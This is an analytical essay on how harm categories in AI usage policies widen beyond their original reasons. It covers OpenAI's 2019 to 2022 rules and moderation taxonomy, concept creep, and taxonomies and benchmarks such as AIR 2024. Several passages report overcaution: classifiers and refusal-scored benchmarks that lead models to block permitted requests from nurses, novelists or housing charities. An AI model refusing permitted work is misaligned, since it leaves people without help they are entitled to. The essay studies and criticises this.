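# When harm categories in AI safety policies expand beyond their original justification

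## What a harm category is and what counts as expanding it

A *harm category* is a named class of uses or outputs that a company building AI models restricts because it believes they cause harm. Examples include self-harm and misinformation, and since 2025 some companies have added signs of psychosis and emotional dependence on a chatbot. A category can determine whether a nurse gets an answer about overdoses, whether a campaign may draft its leaflets with a model, and whether a customer loses an account.

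Companies rewrite these categories as models improve, legislators act, and reports of injuries come in. Some rewrites extend a category beyond its original justification. This may correct a failure to foresee a way people could be hurt. It may also apply the word "safety" to a dispute about politics or manners, giving one side authority it hasn't earned by argument. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms, most of them from psychology and safety engineering.

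### Where a category lives

A harm category usually exists in four places. The most visible is the *usage policy*, the company's published rules for its customers. The second is the *model specification*, which describes how the model itself should behave. The third is a *taxonomy*, a structured list of defined categories. Developers use it to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts messages into those categories. The fourth is enforcement, which is what the company actually blocks, reviews or punishes.

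A usage policy, a model specification and a classifier can define the same harm category differently. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a teenager hides her meals from her parents. A usage policy that bans *promoting* disordered eating does not prohibit this request. The model specification might call for writing the scene but leaving out calorie counts and purging methods. The classifier will probably give the scene a high score if the people who labelled its training data had a single box for "self-harm and eating disorders" and none for fiction. The outcome then depends on the score at which the company blocks a reply, and on whether a person reviews the case before a warning goes out.

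A company can widen a harm category without changing its published policy, by relabelling training data or lowering the score at which its classifier blocks content. Anyone who compares only published policies will miss these expansions. A company can also announce a wider category that has little effect because nobody retrained the classifier.

Even a policy's stated purpose can change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described the rules in its *Usage Policy* (2024) as "intended to help our users stay safe" and to ensure responsible use. A later version gives the aim as preventing products from being used "to create or contribute to real-world harm". The new wording probably describes the old rules better and extends them very little. It appears to add victims who never used the product, but the 2024 rules already covered weapons and fraud, which mostly hurt people other than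 the user.

### The original justification

When a company first adopts a harm category, it gives or at least implies a reason. This reason, the *original justification*, has four parts: the harm, the victim, the causal route from the model's output to the harm, and the evidence that the route is real.

When a policy bans content that promotes eating disorders, for example, the harm is illness and sometimes death. The victim is a user, probably a young one, who asks for "thinspiration", receives tips or pictures, and imitates them. For evidence, *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) cites tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Text chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of the group's prompts, and 32% of the pictures from image generators showed unhealthy bodies. These figures are evidence that the tools produce such material on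 request, which is one step in the route to harm, but they don't measure how many users then fell ill.

Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams to show causal routes. An undesired event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the measures meant to interrupt the chain in between. Fearnley and colleagues draw one for toxic chatbot output, with poor monitoring by developers among the causes and minor and major psychological harm among the consequences. A company that had to fill in such a diagram for each harm category would find it harder to skip a step in the causal route.

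### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term *concept creep* for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples was bullying, which the Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus defined narrowly in the 1970s, as The Conversation's *Do we claim bullying too often* recounts. The behaviour had to be intentional and repeated, and the bully had to have more power than the victim, so a single cruel remark or a fight between equals didn't count.

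Later researchers loosened all of these conditions. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, sort the changes by direction. *Vertical expansion* brings in milder cases of the same thing, such as a one-off or unintended act. *Horizontal expansion* brings in different kinds of thing, such as acts among adults at work, shunning rather than threats, and abuse over the internet. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* points out that a concept can also shed its milder cases, which is contraction in Haslam's scheme.

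Critics sometimes say a category has expanded when it has not. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, in which the word "addiction" shifted away from substances and towards behaviours such as gaming. But they also describe a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual, from 1980 to 2013. Contrary to expectation, it found no general loosening, although attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and a few other diagnoses had clearly widened. A similar method would be useful for AI safety policies. Reviewers could apply last year's rule and this year's rule to the same set of conversations and count those whose classification changes.

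Haslam regards the effects of concept creep as mixed. A wider concept of abuse lets people recognise negligent parenting as a wrong, but it may also make them over-sensitive to small harms, make serious ones seem trivial and limit what people can say. People with a broader concept of mental illness view seeking help more favourably, which is a gain only if they need it.

### Fearnley and Habli on "safety"

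Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, apply Haslam's idea to the word "safety". They take their baseline from safety science, the discipline that developed around reactors, aircraft and similar machinery. In that field, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Health includes severe psychological injury such as trauma, and engineers also worry about cockpit displays that overload the pilot, but ordinary unhappiness does not count as a safety harm.

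They give three reasons for choosing this definition. Much AI safety research already borrows its methods from safety science. The definition is also built into industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which governs electronic safety systems, and companies use compliance with these standards as evidence that they have met legal requirements. Finally, the definition is clear enough to measure against.

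From this baseline, Fearnley and Habli trace a horizontal expansion to systemic injustice, meaning damage to whole communities or institutions. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for instance, counted influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among "safety-relevant properties". Fearnley and Habli's other horizontal case is existential risk, the risk that highly capable AI escapes human control and destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. They treat it as a new kind of harm because it includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. That classification is debatable, since extinction is also among the most severe possible harms to human health.

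The vertical expansion concerns health. Researchers who once looked for injury and trauma now also look for distress, over-dependence and loneliness, and some have proposed safety benchmarks that score a model's effect on users' mental health. Fearnley and Habli cite a study, EmoAgent, in which more than 34.4% of participants deteriorated after regular conversations with character-based chatbots. Those participants were users simulated by a language model, so the figure is weaker evidence about people than it looks. Fearnley and Habli are more persuasive when they explain the expansion by the fact that a chatbot, unlike a pressure valve, can hold an intimate, personalised conversation with a vulnerable teenager.

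They see two main benefits in a wider idea of harm. Developers who accept it will look at more of what their systems do and will have to write better safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Once "harm" can mean many things, developers must specify which harms they have dealt with and for whom. The drawbacks they list include factional quarrels within the field, an overloaded discipline, a term too vague to guide anybody, and the danger of "safetywashing", in which a developer passes off a general gain in capability as a gain in safety. They decline to judge whether the expansion is progress or regress overall.

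### Does the baseline assume what is in dispute?

The baseline for measuring expansion had already moved. *Risk of What?*, a draft by Fearnley, Habli and eight colleagues, explains that system safety historically dealt with people and property, and that researchers added the environment more recently because of the climate crisis. If Fearnley and Habli had started measuring a few decades earlier, pollution would have counted as creep.

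Haslam followed single concepts through time, but Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they also compare safety in general with AI safety in particular. This makes it harder to show that the concept has expanded, because someone who never held the engineering definition hasn't stretched it by using another one.

Other people tell the history differently. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reports that for most of the preceding decade a small group used the phrase for catastrophic risks, while people who studied bias thought of themselves as working in another field. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that foundational work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that the UK institute was trying to narrow it. The original meaning included bias if Nelson is right, extinction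 but not bias if Albergotti is right, and neither if Fearnley and Habli are right. But Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the Blueprint's concern with discrimination as part of a view that draws on conventional safety science.

Fearnley and Habli's map is still useful because they are open about where it starts. For a company's own categories, though, the justification the company gave when it adopted the category is a less disputable baseline. We can ask whether a 2026 rule still fits the reasons the company published in 2022 without settling what "safety" has always meant.

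The joint draft proposes including psychological harm in safety assessments and excluding systemic harm, because existing methods of risk analysis can't handle effects that run through politics, culture and economics over many years. It sets the bar for psychological harm very low, so that frustration and sadness qualify. But its definition of safety limits the effect of that low bar, because a system that causes some frustration is still safe if the risk is acceptable. A company that borrows the broad definition of harm and bans everything it covers has removed this limit.

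### Changes that resemble expansion

A harm category expands when its rule covers conversations that a fair reader of the old version would have left out. If a company rewrites a rule and it covers the same conversations as before, with fewer disputes over borderline cases, the company has clarified the wording, even if the policy is now longer. Catching more of the people who break an unchanged rule is tighter enforcement.

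The same technical change can enforce a harm category more strictly or expand it. Suppose a company lowers the score at which its classifier blocks a conversation, and the filter stops another 1,000 conversations a day. If 900 of them broke the written rule, the change is mostly stricter enforcement. But if 900 came from novelists and nurses whose requests the rule allowed, the category has grown in practice, even if the policy's wording stayed the same.

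Recognising a new harm differs from horizontal expansion because the company adds a category with its own harm, victim, causal route and evidence. Horizontal expansion puts the new harm under an existing name, so the existing category's evidence and seriousness seem to apply to it too. For example, researchers called online abuse among schoolchildren "cyberbullying" when they could have given it a separate term and definition. That may have been reasonable, but someone still had to show that what they knew about playground bullying also held online.

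Only a rule-by-rule comparison of the old and new texts will show whether a revision changed what a company forbids or just clarified it. The company's own description isn't enough. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) presented that year's revision as an effort "to provide greater clarity and detail", in response to user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities. Feedback about a confusing sentence might well lead only to clearer wording, but a new product or law can easily change what the company forbids.

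### Contested value judgments

A *contested value judgment* is a question on which informed people agree about the facts but still disagree because they care about different things.

Consider what an image generator should return when somebody asks for a picture of an auto mechanic. Two people might agree on the proportion of women among working mechanics, and even on how far such pictures affect what children imagine themselves becoming. One still wants the pictures to match the workforce and the other wants them to show a wider range of people. More measurement won't help them. (The episode in which Google's Gemini model depicted America's founding fathers as Black, which Albergotti also mentions, is a less pure example, since those pictures were historically wrong.)

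The label "safety" matters here because safety work assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and can be measured, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in a footnote to *What Is AI Safety?*. A safety team assigned to reduce unrepresentative images will look for ways to reduce them, and no longer discusses whether they are a harm at all. Securitization theory, the study of how people come to treat an issue as a threat, examines this kind of step.

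### How broad should "safety" be?

After the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had "stretched" safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun." Writers who want a narrower term like to quote him, but his full comment, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), gives them less support. He hoped the stretching was an admission that the existential-risk framing had been "unduly restrictive", and he wanted democratic participation in turning the declaration's values into regulation. His Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt objected that the summit had defined safety too narrowly.

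Albergotti argues against breadth on practical grounds. The US workplace safety agency protects people from physical harm at work, and nobody asks it to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions. He expects that a body responsible for every downside of AI would do most of its job badly, and that fights over diversity in images would hinder work on bioweapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for many years, told him that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Yudkowsky also guessed that some researchers on bias were broadening the word to stop work on extinction.

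On the other side, Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023), held that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe also means dealing with risks to those values. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) called for an "expansive" definition, arguing that remedies for documented harms and for possible existential harms probably depend on the same institutional capabilities. This contradicts Albergotti on a point of fact, and both seem partly right. A regulator that can demand information from developers can use that power to address either kind of harm. But experts who know how to keep a model from helping with a pathogen have no special competence in judging a bank's lending model.

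Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased hiring decision or a catastrophe. Work on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people already harmed, or on human flourishing mostly falls outside, however valuable it is. So they would accept the values that Lazar and Nelson mention as safety concerns only where someone could show a harm.

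One of their arguments is that the field is more coherent this way. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and dividing research into "social" and "catastrophic" hides this shared cause. This is a good argument. Their other argument, that a community will reduce the most harm if it ranks projects purely by expected harm reduction, is close to true by definition. It assumes that people can make such rankings across very different fields, and that the shared label does no political harm, which Albergotti denies.

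Even if they are right, their conclusion is about which research belongs together. A company is justified in refusing a user's request on safety grounds only if the harm is likely and serious enough to outweigh what the user loses. Any test for a justified category has to check that condition separately.

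## 2019 to 2022: the first rules for language models and the reasons given

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, but withheld the full version. It explained why, more than a year before it had paying customers to write rules for. Its reasons are the closest thing to an original justification for later rules on misinformation. They did not concern self-harm, which OpenAI first defined in 2021 without explanation.

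### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI argued that trolls and fake accounts were already active online, and that a model that wrote fluent text on demand would make disinformation campaigns cheaper. The victims would mostly be the general public, who would "need to become more skeptical of text they find online".

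OpenAI's evidence supported the first step of the route, that the tool can produce the material. On a familiar topic such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample in about half of its attempts, and it did worse on technical topics. After further training on Amazon reviews, it could also write a review with a chosen star rating. OpenAI had no evidence yet that anyone would use GPT-2 this way, or that readers would believe the results.

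OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It first released a version with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion in the full model. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million and gave larger versions to partners in AI and security research. It judged the May version riskier than the first, but thought other developers were already well able to build something similar. When it released the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was weak reassurance, because most people who might misuse the full model had not had access to it until then.

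### Approving applications

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive a reply. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so the company could cut off a customer, which would be impossible if the customer had downloaded a copy. OpenAI (2020) promised to cut off access for "obviously harmful use-cases, such as harassment, spam, radicalization, or astroturfing" (faking grassroots support).

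By September OpenAI also had a general test, under which it would end access for uses that caused "physical, emotional, or psychological harm to people". The July wording, "physical or mental harm", probably meant the same thing. OpenAI had also written in July, when its rules were still new, that it expected "to expand and refine these categories" with experience.

OpenAI had to approve every application before launch. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, because a product that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was especially easy to abuse. A developer could lower the risk by having a person check the output, or by limiting its length or topic.

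These rules rested on a broad idea of safety. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021) quotes OpenAI's definition as freedom from conditions that can cause "physical, psychological, or social harm to people", with examples that include distress and misinformation as well as death and injury. Before the company defined its first content categories, its concept of safety was already broader than the safety-science baseline that Fearnley and Habli use. Because OpenAI's definition already included distress, a later rule that mentions distress does not widen the company's own idea of safety, though it may well widen the category it is added to.

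The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) goes back to 26 February 2021, when the company "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". "Clarified" implies that the ban already existed, and the entry gives no reason for it. A developer on OpenAI's forum guessed, in *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, that the aim was to prevent "endless amounts of misinformation", which fits the fears of 2019. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 222* records allegations that Thoughts, a tweet generator built on GPT-3, produced toxic tweets when prompts concerned minority groups. If such cases prompted the ban, the harm at issue was abuse rather than falsehood, and the ban is poor evidence of how OpenAI then thought about misinformation.

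AI21 Labs, another developer of language models, made it easier to see how it expected generated text to cause harm. Its *Usage Guidelines* barred customers from automatically posting generated text where more than 100 people might see it. A bot could post in a team's seven-person Slack channel, but a person had to check each tweet from a Twitter bot. The guidelines also required that the first person to see the text not be misled into thinking a human had written it. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* similarly allowed openly labelled work, letting people publish a book they had co-written with the model if they put their name to it and made the AI's role unmistakable.

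On 12 March 2021 OpenAI added "detailed case-by-case requirements", some of which developers quoted in a forum thread called *Content Completer requirements library*. A tool that continued a user's text could return at most 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and no tool could write more than about two sentences on a topic of the user's choosing. According to another thread, *Confused with the use case guideline*, OpenAI sometimes approved summarizers that accepted up to 150 tokens and screened out text its filter rated unsafe. Newcomers complained that older products ignored these limits, and one got 147 tokens from a competitor's tool. An OpenAI employee answered that mitigating factors, such as an approval under earlier rules, could explain the difference.

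OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company capped the length of output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the caps "had little effect on policy violations". OpenAI staff came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. If so, a limit of two sentences still allowed the more dangerous format, and the ban on tweet generators addressed the risk better than the caps did.

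### From applications to content

In November 2021 OpenAI dropped its waiting list and added content guidelines to its rules. OpenAI (2021) prohibited customers from knowingly generating, or allowing others to knowingly generate, nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware.

*Deception* meant content "that is false or misleading", with fraud and the spreading of disinformation as examples. The definition is broader than its examples. It covers a sincere but mistaken article about vaccines, even though the writer isn't trying to defraud or deceive anyone, and taken literally it also covers fiction. The heading, the examples and the word "knowingly" all suggest that OpenAI meant intentional deceit, and a fair reader would probably have understood it that way. But the wording allowed the broader reading from the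 start, which makes it harder to say whether later misinformation rules expanded the category or spelled out what it already contained.

The separate ban on political content covered anything meant to influence the political process, whether true or false, so even a candidate's accurate leaflet broke the rules.

The *self-harm* category covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", with suicide, cutting and eating disorders as examples. "Depicts" covers much more than the other two verbs, including a memoir of recovery from anorexia and *Romeo and Juliet*.

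OpenAI gave a reason for only one of the nine categories, adult content. It prohibited this because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and it hoped to permit some uses as its filters improved. It may have thought the reason for prohibiting self-harm content was too obvious to state. Suicide is obviously a harm, but it is much less obvious that a depiction of it in generated text would lead someone to attempt it.

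Four months later OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, many of them in ways it had not expected or had not expected to be so common. Its rules and detection had at first focused on risks such as misleading political content, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people roleplaying racist fantasies. This is decent evidence that the fears of 2019 were too narrow. But OpenAI gave no numbers by category, and it mentioned self-harm only as something its new classifiers could detect.

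*Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, still listed approval before launch in June 2022 as one way to enforce a ban on "material harm to individuals, communities, and society". By 25 October, developers who filled in OpenAI's registration form could launch without waiting for approval if they followed its policies and sent an identifier for each end user. On 9 November, three weeks before it opened ChatGPT to the public, OpenAI abolished registration too and relied on automated and manual monitoring.

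Unlike a reviewer, who judges a whole product, a filter classifies only a piece of text. In 2021, for example, a charity that wanted GPT-3 to play distressed callers for training crisis-line volunteers could have explained this to a reviewer, who might have approved the application with conditions. A filter that receives only the simulated caller's messages cannot distinguish them from those of a person in danger.

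The change had advantages. Tens of thousands of developers were using the API by late 2021, and reviews were slow and discretionary. Newcomers also no longer had to compete with firms that held favourable old approvals. But many cases once decided by a person who knew the product now depended on the wording of a category and the labels on the classifier's training data.

### The 2022 moderation taxonomy

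In August 2022 OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) introduced the Moderation endpoint, a free service that scores text by harm category. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described how they had built the classifier. Their taxonomy has five top-level categories:

- Sexual content, from medical or educational material (S0, which they allow) through erotica (S1) and acts that could be illegal in real life (S2) to content involving minors (S3).
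- Hateful content, from neutral or contextualized statements (H0) through derogatory stereotypes (H1) to threats and calls for violence (H2).
- Violence, from neutral depictions in context (V0) through threats or support for violence (V1) to extremely graphic violence (V2).
- Self-harm, with no levels.
- Harassment, also with no levels.

The classifier gives eight scores, one for each top-level category and one each for S3, H2 and V2.

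The full definition of self-harm reads: "Content that contains a graphic description or shows support for self-harm." This is narrower than the 2021 usage rule, because a description must be graphic to count and eating disorders are not mentioned. A short story in which a character overdoses between chapters arguably falls under the rule but outside the taxonomy. *ProGuard* (2025), a later paper on safety classifiers, gives the 2021 wording, including "depicts" and eating disorders, as the definition in OpenAI's moderation taxonomy. Whether OpenAI appears to have widened the self-harm category after 2022 therefore depends on which text a researcher starts from.

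Markov and colleagues defined a harmless level for sex education, hate speech quoted for comment, and violence in context, but not for a nurse's notes or a bereaved parent's account. A classifier can still learn to allow such notes and accounts if annotators label them as harmless, but the published outline did not guarantee this.

Markov and colleagues called all this content "undesired", which claims less than "harmful". They gave two general reasons for detecting it. Providers want assurance that their models follow their policies, and some customers need control over sensitive uses or want to protect their brands. They acknowledged that what is undesired varies with the use and the region, and that a sentence they would label as violence might be acceptable in fiction. They also reported that much of their data came from a US-centric context and only about 5% of the training samples were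 not in English.

Much of the work went into getting people to apply the definitions consistently. Outside annotators labelled the texts. For each category, OpenAI's own auditors then checked ten texts that the annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model rated more likely than not to be undesired. They did not pick texts at random because an annotator who marked everything as harmless would then have been right nearly every time. When annotators and auditors disagreed, they discussed the case in regular calibration sessions, and the researchers added examples and sharper definitions to the instructions.

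Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts, so the researchers first had GPT-3 write examples from a template with interchangeable parts. In the published version, GPT-3 had to write an online forum post in which a young teenage girl describes a friend's cutting, without using the phrase "self-harm". The researchers then used early versions of the classifier to select real traffic for annotators to label, which raised the share of self-harm texts among those to be labelled from 0.09% to 1.85%.

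They measured the results by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, recall is the share of the category's texts that the classifier catches, and a perfect classifier scores 1. On a test set of public text, the classifier scored 0.807 for self-harm and 0.970 for sexual content. Real traffic was harder to classify. In a separate experiment, a version trained only on public data scored 0.063 on self-harm in customers' traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised that score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. With those labelled samples, the score for sexual content reached 0.943.

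When a category is this rare, even a good classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose one catches 80% of self-harm prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts. Among a million prompts, about 400 concern self-harm, so it would correctly flag about 320 and wrongly flag about 1,000. These error rates are invented, but they show why a company that warned or banned users based on such flags alone could easily punish mostly the wrong people.

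The taxonomy has no category for deception or misinformation. A reader can usually recognise support for self-harm from the words alone, but has to know the facts to recognise a false claim and what the writer believed to recognise deceit. So although OpenAI had rules against self-harm content, deception and misinformation in 2022, its Moderation endpoint had a classifier for only the first of these. OpenAI has since replaced that classifier with one based on GPT-4o, a later model that also reads images (*Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*).

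### What came from social media

OpenAI's 2021 list looks a lot like the rules of websites that host users' posts. Adobe, for example, prohibits the "promotion or glorification of suicide, self-harm, or eating disorders" on its services, and its definition of self-harm content also includes depiction. The resemblance does not prove that either company copied the other, and OpenAI named no platform as its source.

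The classifier's origins are clearer. Markov and colleagues cited YouTube's and Reddit's moderation systems as existing examples of what they wanted to build. They compared their classifier with Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, and trained it partly on public datasets, though they warned that such text was often short and came from places like Twitter. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) also treats OpenAI's enforcement as a form of social media moderation. It uses auto-ethnography, a method in which researchers study their own experience, to examine OpenAI's enforcement in July 2022 alongside Twitter's and Pinterest's.

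On a social network, the reason for a self-harm rule is fairly clear: it protects the audience. Many people see a post, and a vulnerable reader may imitate what she sees. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) describes moderators who check whether a post is illegal or harmful and then act to stop it from spreading, in the most serious cases by reporting the user to legal authorities.

That reasoning suited many of OpenAI's customers in 2021, who were building tools to write advertisements and articles for the public. It is less suited to a private conversation between one person and a model. If a user types that she cut herself last night, nobody else is there to imitate her. She is the person at risk. Blocking her message protects no one and may end the only conversation she is having about it.

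The private setting can justify a stricter rule for the model's replies. Unlike a forum post, a model can adapt its encouragement to one person's fears and continue for hours with nobody else present to object. It can also do harm with sentences that no content rule would catch. Suppose a user mentions that he has said goodbye to his friends and then asks for help with his will. A model that drafts the will and misses the possible warning signs has neither promoted nor depicted self-harm, so a category that describes content does not cover its failure.

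Misinformation also works differently in a language model. Platforms remove false posts because they spread, while a model's false answer to one person goes no further unless that person repeats it. But a model can give the same wrong answer in a million separate conversations, with no single post to find and correct. The 2021 rule addressed customers who *knowingly* generated false content and did nothing for users whom the model misinformed by mistake.

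The table shows the starting point for both categories. "Never stated" means OpenAI gave no reason specific to the category in its 2021 guidelines or in the 2022 taxonomy.

| Category | First definition, November 2021 | Named victim | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (under the heading "Deception") | Content "that is false or misleading", with fraud and disinformation as examples | "Individuals", as targets of fraud; in 2019, the public at large | Never stated for the 2021 rule. In 2019, OpenAI feared that models would make fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper |
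| Self-harm | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", with suicide, cutting and eating disorders as examples | None | Never stated |

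## From 2023: company rules become shared taxonomies, benchmarks and refusals

On 15 February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on applications and content into one usage policy. The merged policy banned offering "tailored legal advice without a qualified person reviewing the information" and put the same condition on financial advice. The health rule was stricter: it banned telling people that they had or didn't have a condition, or how to treat one, with no exception for a doctor's review. OpenAI explained only that it was giving more specific guidance on industries it considered high risk.

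These rules bound only OpenAI's customers, but a clause in one company's policy can change how another company's model behaves. Other firms copy the clause. Researchers sort clauses from many policies into a taxonomy, write test prompts for each category and rank models by how often they refuse. Developers train models on examples from similar categories, and the models refuse more. The advice rule went through most of these steps and lost its conditions early on.

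### Thirty policies compared

Writer, which sells language models to businesses, has an *Acceptable use policy* that bars unreviewed legal, medical and financial advice in nearly the same words OpenAI adopted in January 2024. Coincidence is unlikely, so probably either one company copied the other or both copied a third. Hex, which makes data-analysis software, forbids customers to use its AI features for individualized advice that a licensed professional would ordinarily give. Unlike OpenAI's 2024 rule, Hex's clause has no exception for advice that a professional has reviewed.

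To find out how far such rules had spread, Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use that any developer prohibited, then reread them all and marked which of those uses each policy named. A prohibition counted only if its wording nearly matched the category's. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 prohibited uses.

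Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and 26 banned harassment or abuse. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children came next, with 21 each. Only nine policies restricted political content, eight medical advice and seven weapons. Just four named content about eating disorders. OpenAI's policy did not, although its 2021 rules had. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 prohibited uses, compared with 46 for OpenAI and six for the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

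More developers named misinformation in their policies than named child sexual abuse material. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability. The difference is weak evidence about motives, because all 30 policies also ban unlawful content. That ban already covers child sexual abuse material but not most false statements, so a developer that wanted to prohibit both needed a separate clause only for misinformation.

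The study's similarity scores can also make short policies look more alike than they are. Klyman scored two policies by the share of the 127 categories on which they matched, and counted a match when neither policy mentioned a category. The Technology Innovation Institute prohibits six uses and Together, another developer, prohibits seven. Even if none of these overlapped, the two policies would agree on 114 categories, or 90%. The low agreement between long lists is more informative. Anthropic's policy matched those of Amazon, Cohere, Meta and several others on fewer than 60% of categories.

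Some of the agreement comes from developers reusing each other's policies. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, carry Meta's Llama 2 licence with its list of prohibited uses. Klyman warns that developers who adopt someone else's policy are less likely to consider each provision carefully. If so, the number of companies with a given rule is weak evidence of how many had a reason for it.

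### How AIR 2024 turned clauses into categories

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws on 16 policies from nine developers and on eight government documents: two from the European Union, one from the United States and five from China. The researchers read every line themselves because they worried that a language model might invent risks. They listed each risk the documents named, merged those that differed only in phrasing, and grouped the results from the bottom up. The taxonomy has four levels, with four categories at the top, 16 at the second level, 45 at the third and 314 detailed risks at the bottom.

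The researchers use the advice rule as their worked example. OpenAI's January 2024 policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's rules for its Gemma models prohibited misleading claims of expertise and the unlicensed practice of any profession, including accounting. The researchers put both under "advice in heavily regulated industries". That heading is part of a broader category, "operational misuses", which also covers automated decisions and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. The heading omits the word "tailored" and the exception for professional review, so it now fits a general explanation of tenancy law, which OpenAI had never banned.

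The count of 314 risks overstates how many separate things companies had forbidden. The researchers got 72 privacy risks by combining each kind of violation with each kind of sensitive data, and another 60 risks by combining discriminatory activities with protected characteristics. So 132 of the 314 are combinations, many of which a given company may never have written down.

Companies agreed on broad categories much more than on the specific risks within them. Every policy covered harassment, for example, but the taxonomy divides harassment into 11 detailed risks, from bullying to doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. Only OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited deterring people from democratic participation. No company prohibited using AI to disempower workers, which the White House's 2023 executive order on AI had warned against.

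Including a category in the taxonomy also doesn't mean endorsing it. DeepSeek's policies covered the most headings, partly because Chinese law requires bans on things like "subverting state power". The researchers describe the pressure behind those bans as censorship and note that covering more risks isn't necessarily good. But the taxonomy includes every risk named in any of the documents, so it is broader than any single company's policy.

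The advice category has better support, because governments in all three jurisdictions list it as a concern. This suggests that OpenAI's ban wasn't arbitrary. DeepSeek and Baidu had no such ban, however, and relied on disclaimers that make users bear the risk of inaccurate output.

### From categories to test prompts

A companion benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024, contains 5,694 hand-checked prompts, about 18 for each of the 314 risks. A model scores well by refusing them. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that refusal rates differed widely among 22 leading models, with the highest at 91%.

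Scoring models by whether they refuse makes sense for a request to plan a bombing, but it is harder to defend for a rule that depends on circumstances. For example, a user might ask whether a tenant may withhold rent under a particular lease. OpenAI's 2024 rule would have allowed a housing charity to draft an answer with the model if a lawyer checked it and the charity disclosed the use of AI. A single prompt doesn't show whether a lawyer will check the answer. Scoring by refusal still rewards a model for refusing and counts an answer as a failure, even when the charity's use is permitted.

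*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises related objections to AIR 2024. The benchmark tests models in isolation, on one message at a time, and its makers don't explain how a score translates into risk once people use the model. The paper also credits AIR 2024 with being open about whose values define harm, since anyone can look up the regulations and policies behind each category. This is an advantage over benchmarks whose makers chose categories by intuition, but a company's decision to ban something isn't evidence that it is harmful.

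Like AIR-Bench, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), which ranks models on a suite of standard safety tests, takes its risk categories from developers' acceptable use policies. A company that wants to look safe in public rankings therefore has a reason to make its model refuse requests that competitors prohibit, even if its own policy allows them.

### From rules to training data

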